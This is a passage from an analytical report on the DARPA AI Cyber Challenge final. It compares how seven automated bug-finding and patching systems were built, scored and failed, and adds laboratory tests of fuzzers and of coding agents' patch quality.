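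A PoV can reveal that a patch is incomplete, as it did when RoboDuck worked on SQLite during a practice round. RoboDuck found a real overflow in an extension that handles zip files and began patching it before it had a PoV, because it ran the two jobs in parallel to save time. Once the PoV exposed the problem with the patch, RoboDuck wrote another, this time with an input to test it on. It also found a second overflow in the same extension, and its early patch for that one passed.

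All three teams limited the risk by waiting, which gave their systems time to find a PoV and test the patch properly. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes, FuzzingBrain until halfway through the challenge and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline. In a six-hour challenge, a correct patch was still worth about 5.6 points after RoboDuck's wait, 4.5 after FuzzingBrain's and 3.25 after Lacrosse's. RoboDuck also took its record of successful patches into account. According to Trail of Bits, based on an interview with the team, RoboDuck would submit up to two unproven patches for every confirmed one.

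Team Atlanta had built the same ability into Atlantis but switched it off after long debate and tests on its own benchmark. The team argued that running many agents and picking the best result works only with an oracle, a test that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. For a patch, the PoV is that test. Buttercup and Artiphishell never submitted patches without a PoV either.

The accuracy penalty was light enough that submitting unproven patches could still raise a team's score. Team Atlanta credits RoboDuck with three correct patches that had no PoV and says it would like to explore the approach further. However, a maintainer reviewing such a patch would have no failing input to test it against.

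### Judging reports and assembling bundles

Atlantis and Buttercup called a SARIF report correct only if it matched a crash they had already found, and otherwise gave no answer. This method cannot reject a false report, because failing to find a crash doesn't prove that there isn't one.

Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse mostly relied on a model's judgement and submitted both "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. RoboDuck compared each report with its list of suspected bugs, answered "incorrect" if nothing matched, and changed its answer if new evidence turned up. FuzzingBrain looked for a matching crash and asked three models if it found none, but it only submitted "correct" verdicts. It also used plausible reports to guide its search for PoVs.

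Few points depended on these verdicts, so Team Atlanta planned to spend little on them. Kim and colleagues list $500 for SARIF work out of a model budget of $50,000.

Bundles needed even less extra work, because a system that had written a patch to stop a particular PoV had already matched the two. RoboDuck also linked patches it had written without a PoV to any matching PoV it found later. BugBuster and Lacrosse left SARIF reports out of their bundles.

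### Seven designs and the reasons for them

Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug both worried that their systems could fail with nobody there to restart them, but they reached nearly opposite designs. For Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, separate groups built bug-finders for C, for Java and for both languages, deliberately sharing little code and making different design choices. The C bug-finder heavily modified the program during compilation, which gives a fuzzer more information but can break the build. The multi-language bug-finder made no such changes and relied more on models, so it could keep running if the C one failed. Team Atlanta gave the multi-language bug-finder 37% of the planned model budget, the largest share.

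Atlantis applied the same principle to patching. It had eight patching agents, six built by the team and two public coding agents, Aider and SWE-agent. The team found it easier to build several specialised agents than one that was good at everything. The system stopped as soon as any agent produced a patch that passed. Atlantis was also the only finalist to run a model its own team had trained, a version of Meta's open Llama model that found the code relevant to a patch.

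BugBuster relied mainly on running large numbers of fuzzers, and used models mainly to write seeds and patches and to judge SARIF reports. The team simplified methods from academic papers until they were practical. It ran its one patching agent with 16 combinations of settings and background information. lkmidas isn't sure that choosing stability over novelty was right, and adds that the system still became complicated because each practice round exposed problems that needed new parts.

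The ACTION AI Institute describes Shellphish as a group of researchers from UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State and Purdue. The team tried to cover as many techniques as possible. Its system, Artiphishell, had 53 components, and the team wrote its own platform to start them when needed and pass data between them. Artiphishell resembled Atlantis in breadth, but its components depended on this platform, whereas Team Atlanta had tried to keep a fault in one part of Atlantis from spreading to the others.

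Trail of Bits and Theori both divided the work into small tasks, but they differed over who should decide the next step. In Buttercup, Trail of Bits' engineers set most of the sequence in advance and used models where conventional tools fell short. Its patching agents worked in sequence to find the cause, choose a strategy and write the code, and another agent reviewed failures. Zhang and colleagues count four patching agents, while *Buttercup is now open-source!* (Trail of Bits, 2025) counts seven.

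Trail of Bits believed that mid-tier models would be good enough if the tasks were small. According to the company's *Buttercup*, its system used no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Team Atlanta found that GPT-4o mini often did better on its tasks than larger models or reasoning models. Still, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists two reasoning models, o4-mini and o3, among the three models that Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, used most.

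RoboDuck gave its agents much more freedom, within the limits of their tools. It organised everything around a list of suspected bugs. If a static analyser's warning, a fuzzer's crash and a SARIF report were about the same mistake, RoboDuck grouped them under one entry, along with any patches and PoVs.

One of the smallest teams built FuzzingBrain, keeping the architecture simple and focusing on a variety of strategies. The system had 23 strategies that used models, ten for PoVs and 13 for patches. Each was a separate Python program, and they ran in parallel on about 100 machines. AI wrote more than 90% of the code, which sped up development but made the system harder to debug because the team didn't know the code well. In the final, a parameter missing from one function call caused the patch checks to crash without warning, and the system submitted many patches without testing them.

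The same team also had to limit its searches. A project could have more than 50 combinations of harness and sanitizer, and in one practice round FuzzingBrain ran out of OpenAI credits, partly because it spent them on harnesses that could not reach the bug. For the final, the team set time limits and switched off the sanitizer that detects undefined behaviour, such as some integer overflows. This saved money, but the system could no longer prove bugs that only that sanitizer would report.

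Lacrosse was an update of a system its team had built almost ten years earlier. A Lisp program distributed tasks to 300 to 500 fuzzing agents, while models described each crash, voted on suspected bugs and planned patches. Lacrosse tried cheap models first and moved on to more expensive ones when the cheap ones failed. Trail of Bits describes the design as favoring the proven reliability of fuzzing over experimental AI.

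### How much to leave to the model

Theori made the strongest case for relying on models. It argued that a system built around agents would improve automatically as models improved, and that such agents already looked promising for security work in 2023. It also admitted that it found this the most exciting way to build a system. The company had plenty of experience with fuzzing, including from Mayhem, so it didn't choose agents because fuzzing was unfamiliar. In its view, a system that fuzzes first and uses models only for patches can be competitive but makes little use of what models can do. The FreeRDP overflow supports this view, because Theori's agent triggered a bug that its fuzzers had missed.

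In *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Taesoo Kim says Team Atlanta was sceptical of AI at first but changed its mind completely during the competition. The team still considered conventional program analysis essential, but found that the tools needed a lot of work. Existing tools for concolic execution, for example, were not ready for programs as large as those in the competition, so the team had to extend them or write its own.

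A team's description of its design is not always a good guide to how much it used models. Trail of Bits (2025) published each team's spending in the final, and the last column below is calculated from those figures.

| System | Models ($ thousand) | Cloud computing ($ thousand) | Models' share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Buttercup | 21.1 | 18.5 | 53% |
| RoboDuck | 11.5 | 20.3 | 36% |
| Atlantis | 29.4 | 73.9 | 28% |
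| FuzzingBrain | 12.2 | 63.2 | 16% |
| Lacrosse | 0.6 | 7.1 | 8% |
| Artiphishell | 2.9 | 54.9 | 5% |
| BugBuster | 1.1 | 38.7 | 3% |

Buttercup, which was supposed to use models only where other tools fell short, spent almost twice as much on them as the "LLM-first" RoboDuck and sent them more than 100,000 requests. The figures are a rough measure because models differ in price and several systems stalled partway through the final. Artiphishell's low figure may also be partly due to a mistake the team made in setting its model budget.

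The designs were more alike than some teams thought when the results came out. Theori wrote that no other team had models write PoVs directly, but the released code shows that Atlantis, Buttercup, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell did so too. Theori's own system, RoboDuck, also ran fuzzers and a conventional static analyser. Every system, however much it relied on models, accepted a PoV only when the program actually failed.

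There is some evidence about which components were useful. Sheng and colleagues report that in the practice rounds FuzzingBrain's models found nearly all of its PoVs, and its fuzzer found only one or two. But that fuzzer was plain libFuzzer, and the team thinks it missed bugs by not using other fuzzers. Zhang and colleagues found that directed fuzzing, one of the more laborious conventional techniques, did not help Atlantis or BugBuster find any delta-scan bugs that systems without it had missed.

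Nobody has yet moved all these techniques onto one platform and compared them with equal resources. Zhang and colleagues thought this would be too expensive for their own study. They expect the stronger models of 2026 to allow simpler designs with more autonomy. They also expect conventional tools to remain useful, because models still hallucinate and can give different answers to the same question.

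## What the final scores show about running unattended

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 injected vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Some sources give lower percentages because DARPA first put the number of injected bugs at 70. Carney's slides from the announcement give 77% found and 61% patched, and CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* repeats those figures. The competition's administrator later recounted the injected bugs and arrived at 63, the number Zhang and colleagues also give, but the numbers found and patched didn't change.

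DARPA's corrected announcement still wrongly describes the 68% as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 vulnerabilities the systems patched were 68% of all 63, and 80% of the 54 they found.

The announcement compares these results with the semifinal's 37% and 25%. It is hard to know how much of the rise came from better systems. lkmidas recalls that semifinal budgets were hundreds of times smaller and that each challenge lasted about four hours, compared with six or 12 in the final. The final also left out the Linux kernel, where only one team had found anything in the semifinal.

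### What each system managed alone

The 86% includes every injected bug that at least one of the seven systems found, and no single system came close to that figure. Buttercup, which finished second, found 28 vulnerabilities and produced 19 successful patches, according to Trail of Bits. At least one of the 28 was a real bug, so Buttercup found at most 27, or 43%, of the injected bugs.

For the other systems, minimum counts can be calculated from the points. A PoV earned at most 2 points and a patch at most 6, so Atlantis, with 79.7 points for PoVs, must have proved at least 40 vulnerabilities. The table gives these minimums for every system except Buttercup, and its last column comes from Carney's slides. The counts include real bugs.

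| System | Vulnerabilities proved | Successful patches | Submissions correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Atlantis | 40 or more | 29 or more | 91% |
| Buttercup | 28 | 19 | 89% |
| RoboDuck | 30 or more | 19 or more | 44% |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 or more | 13 or more | 54% |
| Artiphishell | 24 or more | 10 or more | 95% |
| BugBuster | 36 or more | 3 or 4 | 89% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 43% |

If Atlantis submitted its PoVs about as promptly as Buttercup did, it proved about 43 vulnerabilities, some of them real rather than planted. That would be roughly two-thirds of the number the organisers had planted. Anyone who installs just one of these systems is likely to get a result closer to two-thirds than to 86%, even on software as well prepared for fuzzing as the contest's.

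The final scores spread the teams out much further than the discovery counts do:

| System | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Atlantis | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
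| Artiphishell | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| BugBuster | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Atlantis scored 79% more than Buttercup, but only about half of what a perfect system would have scored on the injected bugs alone. Excluding Lacrosse, the best PoV score was less than twice the worst, while the best patch score was 12 times the worst. Breakdowns caused much of that spread.

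### Six days without an operator

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability. Atlantis kept scoring through all seven phases. Buttercup was competitive early but gained little after phase 3, and RoboDuck gained little after phase 4.

The most likely cause is a full-scan challenge in phase 3 that used the whole of Wireshark. The program compiles into 47 harnesses of about 455 MB each, or 20.9 GB in total. Zhang and colleagues say the challenge needed about 1 TB of disk space, roughly what a system would use if it kept a separate copy of the build for each harness. A system that doesn't manage its disk space carefully can fill the disk and crash. RoboDuck was still reporting model activity for a phase 1 challenge during phase 3, so it may also have failed to clear away finished work.

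This explanation is unproven. The traces are incomplete because the teams chose which records to upload, and they are hard to interpret because each system ran many processes in parallel on many machines. RoboDuck also kept scoring for a phase after the Wireshark challenge appeared. A slowly filling disk would explain that, but so would an unrelated fault.

The diagnosis also comes largely from rivals. Taesoo Kim, Team Atlanta's leader, directed the study, and members of his team did most of the analysis. Six of the 23 authors work for Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest. Members of the FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse teams were also authors, while Trail of Bits and Theori gave only feedback and materials. ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta funded the work. These ties matter more for the study's opinion that Atlantis struck the best balance of research, engineering and strategy,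 and for its guesses about why other systems stopped, than for the scores, which match the ones DARPA showed on stage. The study does report Atlantis's failures.

Lacrosse broke down because the machine running its central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. The worker agents got all their tasks from that scheduler, so the whole system stopped. Lacrosse scored for one PoV, one patch and one bundle. It had also submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability. Those duplicates are probably why DARPA honoured the team for a PoV success rate above 95%.

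BugBuster kept running but lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission process, according to the team's account, which Zhang and colleagues cite. Its score is the most misleading of the seven because it had the second-highest PoV total, ahead of Buttercup and RoboDuck, but came sixth. If it had earned patch and bundle points in the same proportion to its PoV points as Buttercup did, it would have finished second with about 300 points. This rough estimate assumes that BugBuster's patches were as good as Buttercup's, which is uncertain because BugBuster did not run the projects' own tests.

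lkmidas, who was the team's main tester, published a recap about 12 hours before the results and was already worried, noting that faults with no obvious symptoms, such as a badly configured component, could go unnoticed for a long time.

The winner, Atlantis, also had an invisible failure. It did nothing useful on either of the Java challenges based on Apache POI, a library that reads Microsoft Office files, but it kept sending the organisers the signal that it was running. POI contained seven injected bugs, one in nine of the total. No team patched any of the seven, so Atlantis probably lost little more than 14 points.

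Artiphishell's model budget was wrong, and FuzzingBrain's patch checks crashed. So all seven systems had at least one serious fault within six days, even though three earlier rehearsals were meant partly to expose such faults.

### Why the rehearsals didn't catch everything

Success in a small test did not reliably predict success in a longer one. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* describes Buttercup as the best system in the first rehearsal, where it found and patched a bug in both challenges and spent about $1,000 of a $30,000 budget. It then "crashed hard" in the second rehearsal.

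42-b3yond-6ug learned a similar lesson from the semifinal, where its system did nothing on one or two challenges because of build errors the team had never seen in testing. For the final, the team collected more than 200 known bugs from over 80 projects, and about 80 of them, in 40 projects, were usable. But the team usually restarted its tests when somebody added a feature, so the complete system rarely ran uninterrupted for long. lkmidas envied Trail of Bits for automatically running a whole task after every change to Buttercup. Such a test catches a broken component quickly, but it is unlikely to reveal that a disk fills up after three days.

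Team Atlanta came close to losing nearly everything. Its system, Atlantis, had a rule against patching harnesses, which it identified by looking for "fuzz" in the file path. The team had already submitted its intended final version when it ran one more test, a few hours before the deadline, and noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names. With those names, Atlantis would have treated every file as a harness and patched nothing.

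None of the projects in the scored round had the prefix. If they had, and the team had skipped that last test, Atlantis would have kept its points for PoVs and SARIF reports but lost almost all the rest. It would have finished sixth with about 86 points, even though its ability to find vulnerabilities would have been the same.

### Small faults that lost findable bugs

Other faults made a system miss one or two bugs without stopping it. Zhang and colleagues identified several of these faults when they examined bugs that systems had missed in the final but that ordinary fuzzing could find in the laboratory.

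The injected bug in dav1d, a video decoder, was an integer overflow, which AddressSanitizer doesn't check for. Only Buttercup successfully used the sanitizer for undefined behaviour, which FuzzingBrain had switched off.

One systemd bug caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once saw no crash and threw away an input that worked. The organisers ran inputs repeatedly and would have seen the crash.

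Removing duplicates too aggressively had a similar effect in shadowsocks-libev, which had five overflows that differed only in the line where they occurred. A system that grouped crashes by function treated all five as one bug and discarded four of them.

Some projects also departed from the usual OSS-Fuzz set-up. One challenge based on libavif, an image library, used a testing framework that starts its own fuzzer, and PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, downloaded its own copy of the standard Java fuzzer. These projects bypassed the modified fuzzers that some systems had installed. PDFBox contained nine injected bugs, the most of any Java project, so the incompatibility was a serious disadvantage.

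Time limits could do the same damage. One of Atlantis's patching agents could repair a Wireshark bug in later tests, but during the final, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability, and building Wireshark took most of that. The limit was sensible for a system handling dozens of bugs at once, but an engineer would have extended it for a program of that size.

PDFBox also had one harness that led to six bugs, four that made the program exceed its time limit and two that exhausted its memory. Once a fuzzer had found the easiest bug, it kept triggering that one and could not reach two of the others. None of the systems took the natural step of fixing the first bug and fuzzing the repaired program, although they all had components for writing patches.

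### How much of what they submitted was right

RoboDuck lost second place to Buttercup because of wrong submissions. Before penalties, RoboDuck had 227.0 points and Buttercup had 220.0. The accuracy multiplier reduced RoboDuck's score by 16.3 points, leaving it 8.7 points behind, which cost the team $1.5 million in prize money.

Only 61.8% of RoboDuck's PoVs and 31.7% of its patches counted as accurate. Team Atlanta's post uses the system's overall accuracy to calculate a multiplier of 0.9044, a loss of 9.6%. But the organisers applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, and the actual loss was 7.2%. Most of the wrong submissions came in bursts on one or two challenges, so the overall percentages don't represent RoboDuck's accuracy on every challenge. Zhang and colleagues think the bursts probably happened because the system wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

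Trail of Bits also believes that accuracy decided second place, and it is right about the arithmetic. But both systems had stalled by then. They finished 8.7 points apart, less than either could have earned by finding, patching and bundling one more bug early in a challenge, so the order might easily have been different if one of them had kept running for another day.

FuzzingBrain's patches were even less accurate, at 23.3%, and it lost 13.5 points as a result, though it would still have finished fourth without the penalty. Artiphishell's patches were all accurate, but it had far fewer than the leaders. Atlantis reached 83.8% and Buttercup 79.2%, even though both submitted a patch only after it had stopped a PoV. The teams got 91 of 99 bundles right. Seven of the eight wrong ones failed because the patch failed, and the other paired a patch with the wrong bug.

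There are too few SARIF results to conclude much. BugBuster judged 10 of the 13 reports correctly and won an honour for it. Artiphishell judged nine correctly, only one more than it would have scored by always answering "correct". Atlantis matched two of the five false reports to unrelated crashes.

### The 45 minutes and the $152

DARPA reports that teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit patches, compared with two hours in the semifinal, but does not say when it started timing. Buttercup's 19 patches earned 101.2 points, an average of 5.3 out of 6. Under the time multiplier, that score means Buttercup submitted its patches, on average, about 22% of the way through the allotted time, at least 80 minutes after the challenge began. Either other teams were much faster, or DARPA started timing later, such as when a system found the bug.

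CyberScoop quotes Jim O'Neill, then deputy US health secretary, as saying that patching a vulnerability in health care can take 491 days on average. A machine that writes a patch in 45 minutes shortens only the first part of that delay.

The seven teams together spent about $359,000 during the final, 38% of their combined budgets. About $82,000 of that paid for 1.9 million requests to language models, or roughly four cents per request. No team used up either of its budgets, so money did not limit them.

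DARPA also advertised a cost of about $152. On Carney's slides, this is the cost of each success, meaning a PoV, a patch, a SARIF judgement or a bundle. In the written announcement, DARPA instead calls it the cost "per competition task" and compares it favourably with bug bounties, which companies pay to outside researchers who report vulnerabilities.

Neither version of the $152 cost fits the other figures. At $152 per success, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' data contain only about 590 submissions after duplicates are removed, and many of those were wrong. Lacrosse's 1,200 PoVs for one bug may account for much of the difference, if DARPA counted each one as a success. If a "task" means a challenge, each team spent an average of almost $1,000 per challenge.

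A bounty pays for one distinct bug, so it is fairer to compare it with the cost per distinct bug. The teams' total spending was about $6,600 for each injected bug found and $8,300 for each one patched. These figures overstate what a single system would spend, because several teams often paid to find the same bug. Buttercup spent $39,600, or about $1,400 per vulnerability and $2,100 per successful patch, which is probably the best guide to what one user would pay under similar conditions.

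The $1,400 is still less than many bounties, but a bounty pays for a real bug in software where nobody knew there was one to find. The figure also excludes the cost of the harnesses other people had written, the time a maintainer would need to review the results, and the $2 million each finalist received to develop its system.

Trail of Bits also compares the teams by cost per point. RoboDuck had the lowest cost at $151, followed by Buttercup at $181 and Atlantis at $263, while FuzzingBrain spent $490. The company concludes that language models are worth the money, and the ranking by model spending is almost the same as the ranking by score. This is weak evidence because there were only seven systems. A system that keeps running also continues to spend money on models and score points, so spending and score would rise together even if the extra requests contributed little.

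### What a low score means

Lacrosse's and BugBuster's totals are therefore poor evidence about their methods. RoboDuck's total is also misleading, because it earned 106.3 points on Java challenges, close to Atlantis's 122.1, despite its stall and penalty.

The order of the challenges also mattered, and Zhang and colleagues say the organisers assigned them to phases without a deliberate pattern. If Wireshark did bring down Buttercup and RoboDuck, putting that challenge in the last phase might have given both systems several more days to score points. Ordinary fuzzing can find many of the bugs they missed in the later phases.

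The breakdowns should still count against the teams, because DARPA had asked for systems that work with no human in the loop. How well a system keeps running depends on how its team designed it, as the contrast between Atlantis's independent parts and Lacrosse's single scheduler suggests. The scores are reasonable evidence of which system a user could have left alone for a week in the summer of 2025, and Atlantis was well ahead.

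Most users wouldn't need to leave one of these systems alone for a week. An operator who checked once a day would have noticed Lacrosse's dead scheduler and could have freed space on a full disk. The smaller faults are harder to fix this way. When a system discards a valid PoV because the first run didn't crash, or merges five bugs into one, it shows no error and appears healthy. A maintainer running it on ordinary software, with no list of planted bugs, would never notice the missing bugs.

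## Laboratory tests of how hard the bugs were and how good the patches are

The logs from the final rarely show whether a system missed a bug because the bug was too hard or because the system had broken down. To test how hard the bugs were, Zhang and colleagues ran a few basic techniques, of the kind every finalist had used, on the 63 injected vulnerabilities after the contest. They did this in a laboratory, where disks did not fill up and no time went to other challenges. If a basic technique could find or repair a bug there, a finalist should have been able to do so too.

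To test how hard the bugs were to find, the researchers ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, on every harness that could reach an injected bug. Each run used 16 processor cores for up to six hours and ended early if it found all the injected bugs reachable from that harness. They did this three times, using 8,906 core-hours in total, and counted a bug as within the fuzzer's reach if any run found it.

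The repair test used two agents, MultiRetrieval and Claude Code. MultiRetrieval, one of the eight patching agents in Atlantis, has a simple design in which it searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both received the organisers' PoV for each bug, the sanitizer report and the stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to the crash), so neither had to find the bugs. Each agent had three runs per bug and could write up to three patches in a run.

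Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Its training data ended in October 2024, before the final's challenges existed, so it could not have memorised the answers. If a patch compiled, stopped the PoV and passed the project's tests, two security experts checked whether it really fixed the bug.

### What plain fuzzing could find

The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 bugs (54%), including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The table combines these results with those of the contest.

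| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Injected bugs | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Laboratory fuzzer found | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the contest systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Nobody found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Of the 54 bugs the contest systems found, plain fuzzing also found 32 and missed 22. It found two more that all seven systems had missed. The systems probably missed them because of faults like the ones that made systems discard valid PoVs in the live final.

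Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only these basic techniques would have finished in the top three. A rough calculation supports this. At Buttercup's average points per PoV and per patch, 34 PoVs would have earned about 64 points and each correct patch with its bundle would have added about 9, so 17 correct patches would have been enough to beat RoboDuck's 210.7 points.

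That imaginary system has an advantage because the researchers told the fuzzer which harnesses to use, while the real contest systems had to divide their effort among all of them. Giving each of Wireshark's 47 harnesses 16 cores for six hours would take 4,512 core-hours, or 376 cores running for an entire 12-hour challenge.

In other ways the test underestimates fuzzing. The fuzzer, which came from Atlantis, missed 22 bugs in this one set-up. A longer run, a different fuzzer or the sample inputs that some teams had collected in advance might have found some of them.

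The figure for C is high partly because the organisers deliberately made most of the bugs in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd easy to find. These projects contained 21 of the 40 C bugs, and the organisers' notes show that they meant them to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

Java was harder because its programs often expect highly structured input such as XML, and because the sample inputs that OSS-Fuzz supplies for Java projects are poorer. Many of the Java bugs also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

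### What the models added

Of the 22 bugs the fuzzer missed, 15 were in delta-scan challenges. It missed half of the delta-scan bugs but only about a fifth of the full-scan bugs. A fuzzer can't use information about which lines have changed unless it is built to target them, whereas a model can read the change, work out what would go wrong and construct an input to cause it. Some of the curl bugs involved function pointers, which are variables that hold the address of the next function to call. The line that makes the call doesn't name the function, but the systems still worked out how to reach the faulty code.

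Input formats were another obstacle that models could overcome. Triggering one curl bug required a file in which every item starts with its type and length, so a random change to one length can cause everything after it to be misread. A PDFBox bug required a PDF with an embedded XML form, and a POI bug required a valid Excel file that made the program contact an address the attacker chose.

Some bugs could be reached only after the program had transformed the input. Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files, had a path traversal bug that involved URL encoding, the system that web addresses use for special characters. If a program removes every `../` from a file name before decoding it, an attacker can write `%2e%2e%2f`, which passes the check and becomes `../` when decoded. A fuzzer would have to produce those nine characters with little sign of progress, but a model that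 detects that the two steps are in the wrong order can write them immediately. Other bugs required compressed data, particular Unicode characters or text that matched a pattern.

Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the improvement over plain fuzzing. Their best evidence is that Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain added little except models to basic fuzzing, yet each found several bugs that the laboratory fuzzer missed. Buttercup and FuzzingBrain did this without collecting sample inputs in advance.

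BugBuster must have found at least seven of the 22 bugs, even though it relied on fuzzers for its PoVs. Six of the seven systems each found between seven and 16, and the exception must be Lacrosse, which proved only one vulnerability in the whole final. Models wrote some of the fuzzers' starting inputs, but BugBuster's directed fuzzing and collected samples could also explain its result. The study did not remove one component at a time from any system, so it can't show how many of the 22 bugs needed a model.

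Nobody found the remaining seven bugs. Two were in curl, behind several steps of encryption or scrambling. The clearest examples in Java are some of the hangs and memory failures reachable through the PDFBox harness where fuzzers had got stuck in the live final.

When a program hangs, the report shows only what the program was doing when time ran out. Different infinite loops therefore produce nearly identical reports, and a system that removes duplicates treats them as one bug. Each hanging input also occupies the fuzzer until the time limit expires, so a loop that is easy to trigger can keep the fuzzer from reaching the others.

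The lack of a clear crash location also made the loops hard to repair. There were seven Java bugs that neither the contest systems nor the laboratory agents ever patched correctly. Four were infinite loops, three in PDFBox and one in POI. Another was a text pattern that takes extremely long to match against certain inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving agents a conventional tool for analysing such patterns, because models can't reliably work out the worst case themselves.

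### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

MultiRetrieval produced patches that passed every automatic check for 57 of the 63 bugs, and Claude Code did so for 53. The experts then rejected MultiRetrieval's patches for 26 bugs and Claude Code's for 20. That left Claude Code slightly ahead, with 33 correct repairs to MultiRetrieval's 31.

Together, the agents correctly repaired 36 bugs. Most of these had standard fixes close to the crash, such as adding a length check or changing an unsafe XML setting. A few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking competitions, and only needed to be deleted.

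Many of the wrong patches suppressed the symptom but left the bug in place. For the loops in PDFBox, wrong patches commonly added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. This lets the program finish in time, but a legitimate file that needs more repetitions could fail.

Other patches repaired only part of the problem. In systemd and libexif, a function that manages memory left behind a dangling pointer, one that still refers to memory the program has released. The agents cleared the pointer where the crash happened instead of correcting the function, so the same mistake could cause trouble elsewhere. The code for Mongoose, a networking library, exists both as separate files and as one combined file. The sanitizer report listed the separate files, so the agents repaired those and missed the combined one.

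A patch can also remove the vulnerability but change what the program does. One patch for the image library libavif produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels used in colour conversion. In Commons Compress, a correct patch had to reject archive links that pointed outside the destination folder. One agent's patch rewrote relative links as absolute ones, which changes files that were safe. The projects' own tests caught neither mistake.

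Some patches introduced new bugs. An agent working on systemd deleted an instruction that released memory, so the program leaked memory. In shadowsocks-libev, a patch added an unnecessary `break`, so part of the text-encoding code could never run.

Fixing Wireshark's bugs sometimes required knowledge of the project. A network packet can include a field for its length, which an attacker can set to any value. Wireshark has one function for the length given in the packet and another for the number of bytes it has received. Patches that used the first function in a safety check looked reasonable but relied on a value the attacker could control.

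The contest systems together correctly repaired 43 bugs, including 16 that neither laboratory agent did. The agents correctly repaired nine that the contest systems had not. Neither the contest systems nor the agents correctly repaired the remaining 11 bugs, about one in six of the total.

In the final, six of the 37 Atlantis patches that counted towards accuracy were wrong (16%), as were five of Buttercup's 24 (21%). These rates reflect the organisers' manual review. *PatchIsland* (2026), an account of the winning team's patching system, reports that this review required patches to be semantically correct.

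The corresponding laboratory rates were 38% for Claude Code and 46% for MultiRetrieval. Part of the difference probably comes from the contest systems' extra checks, such as testing against several PoVs or asking a model to review the patch. But the contest systems mostly patched bugs they had already triggered and could hold back patches they doubted, while the laboratory agents had to attempt all 63 bugs, including those nobody had found. The figures therefore exaggerate how much better the contest systems were at patching.

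### Newer models on the same bugs

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the patching test with ten combinations of coding agent and model that were current in February 2026. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, all with default settings. Each combination received the same 63 bugs, along with a PoV and a crash report for each bug. It had up to three attempts per bug and received the error messages from any failed attempt. The team then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

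The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 bugs (71%) and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. The comparison probably understates the improvement, because the earlier study counted a bug as repaired if any of three runs succeeded, while the new one ran each combination only once.

Automatic checks would not have shown most of this progress. In the best combinations, about 80% of the patches that passed the checks were correct, which implies that about 56 of the 63 bugs had a passing patch. The 2025 agents had already produced passing patches for 53 and 57 bugs. By the same calculation, the weakest 2026 combination had passing patches for about 60 bugs, more than the best combinations had.

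The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly better than Opus 4.5, while changing the agent around a model usually altered the result by only a few patches. Some models did better in Copilot than in their own developer's agent.

Team Atlanta also sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of fault. The numbers below add up to more than 145 because some patches had more than one.

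| Fault | Patches |
|---|---:|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Suppressed the symptom | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used a function or type that was wrong for the purpose | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of defence | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

Many of the newer agents still trusted the length given in a Wireshark packet. Some of the incorrect patches were for a bug in Log4j, a Java logging library, that resembled one of its well-known past vulnerabilities. A lookup feature allowed the program to fetch objects from remote servers. Many agents restricted the feature to certain protocols, but the correct fix was to disable it.

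The team then tested whether a model could pick the best patch from several agents' attempts. The researchers told the model only that every candidate had passed the automatic checks. Its choices nearly always beat the best single agent on the bugs where at least one candidate was wrong, and otherwise tied with it. Choosing among three patches worked about as well as choosing among ten. During the contest, Team Atlanta had argued that running many agents helps only if a reliable test can pick the best patch. This experiment suggests that comparing patches side by side can partly replace such a test, although it can't help when every candidate is wrong.

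A study by members of the FuzzingBrain team looks more favourable to the agents but applies a weaker standard. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested patching systems on 19 Java bugs from AIxCC delta-scan challenges. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 16. The researchers also built three specialised designs (a fixed sequence of steps, a single agent and a team of agents) and ran each with two models. The best of these repaired 13.

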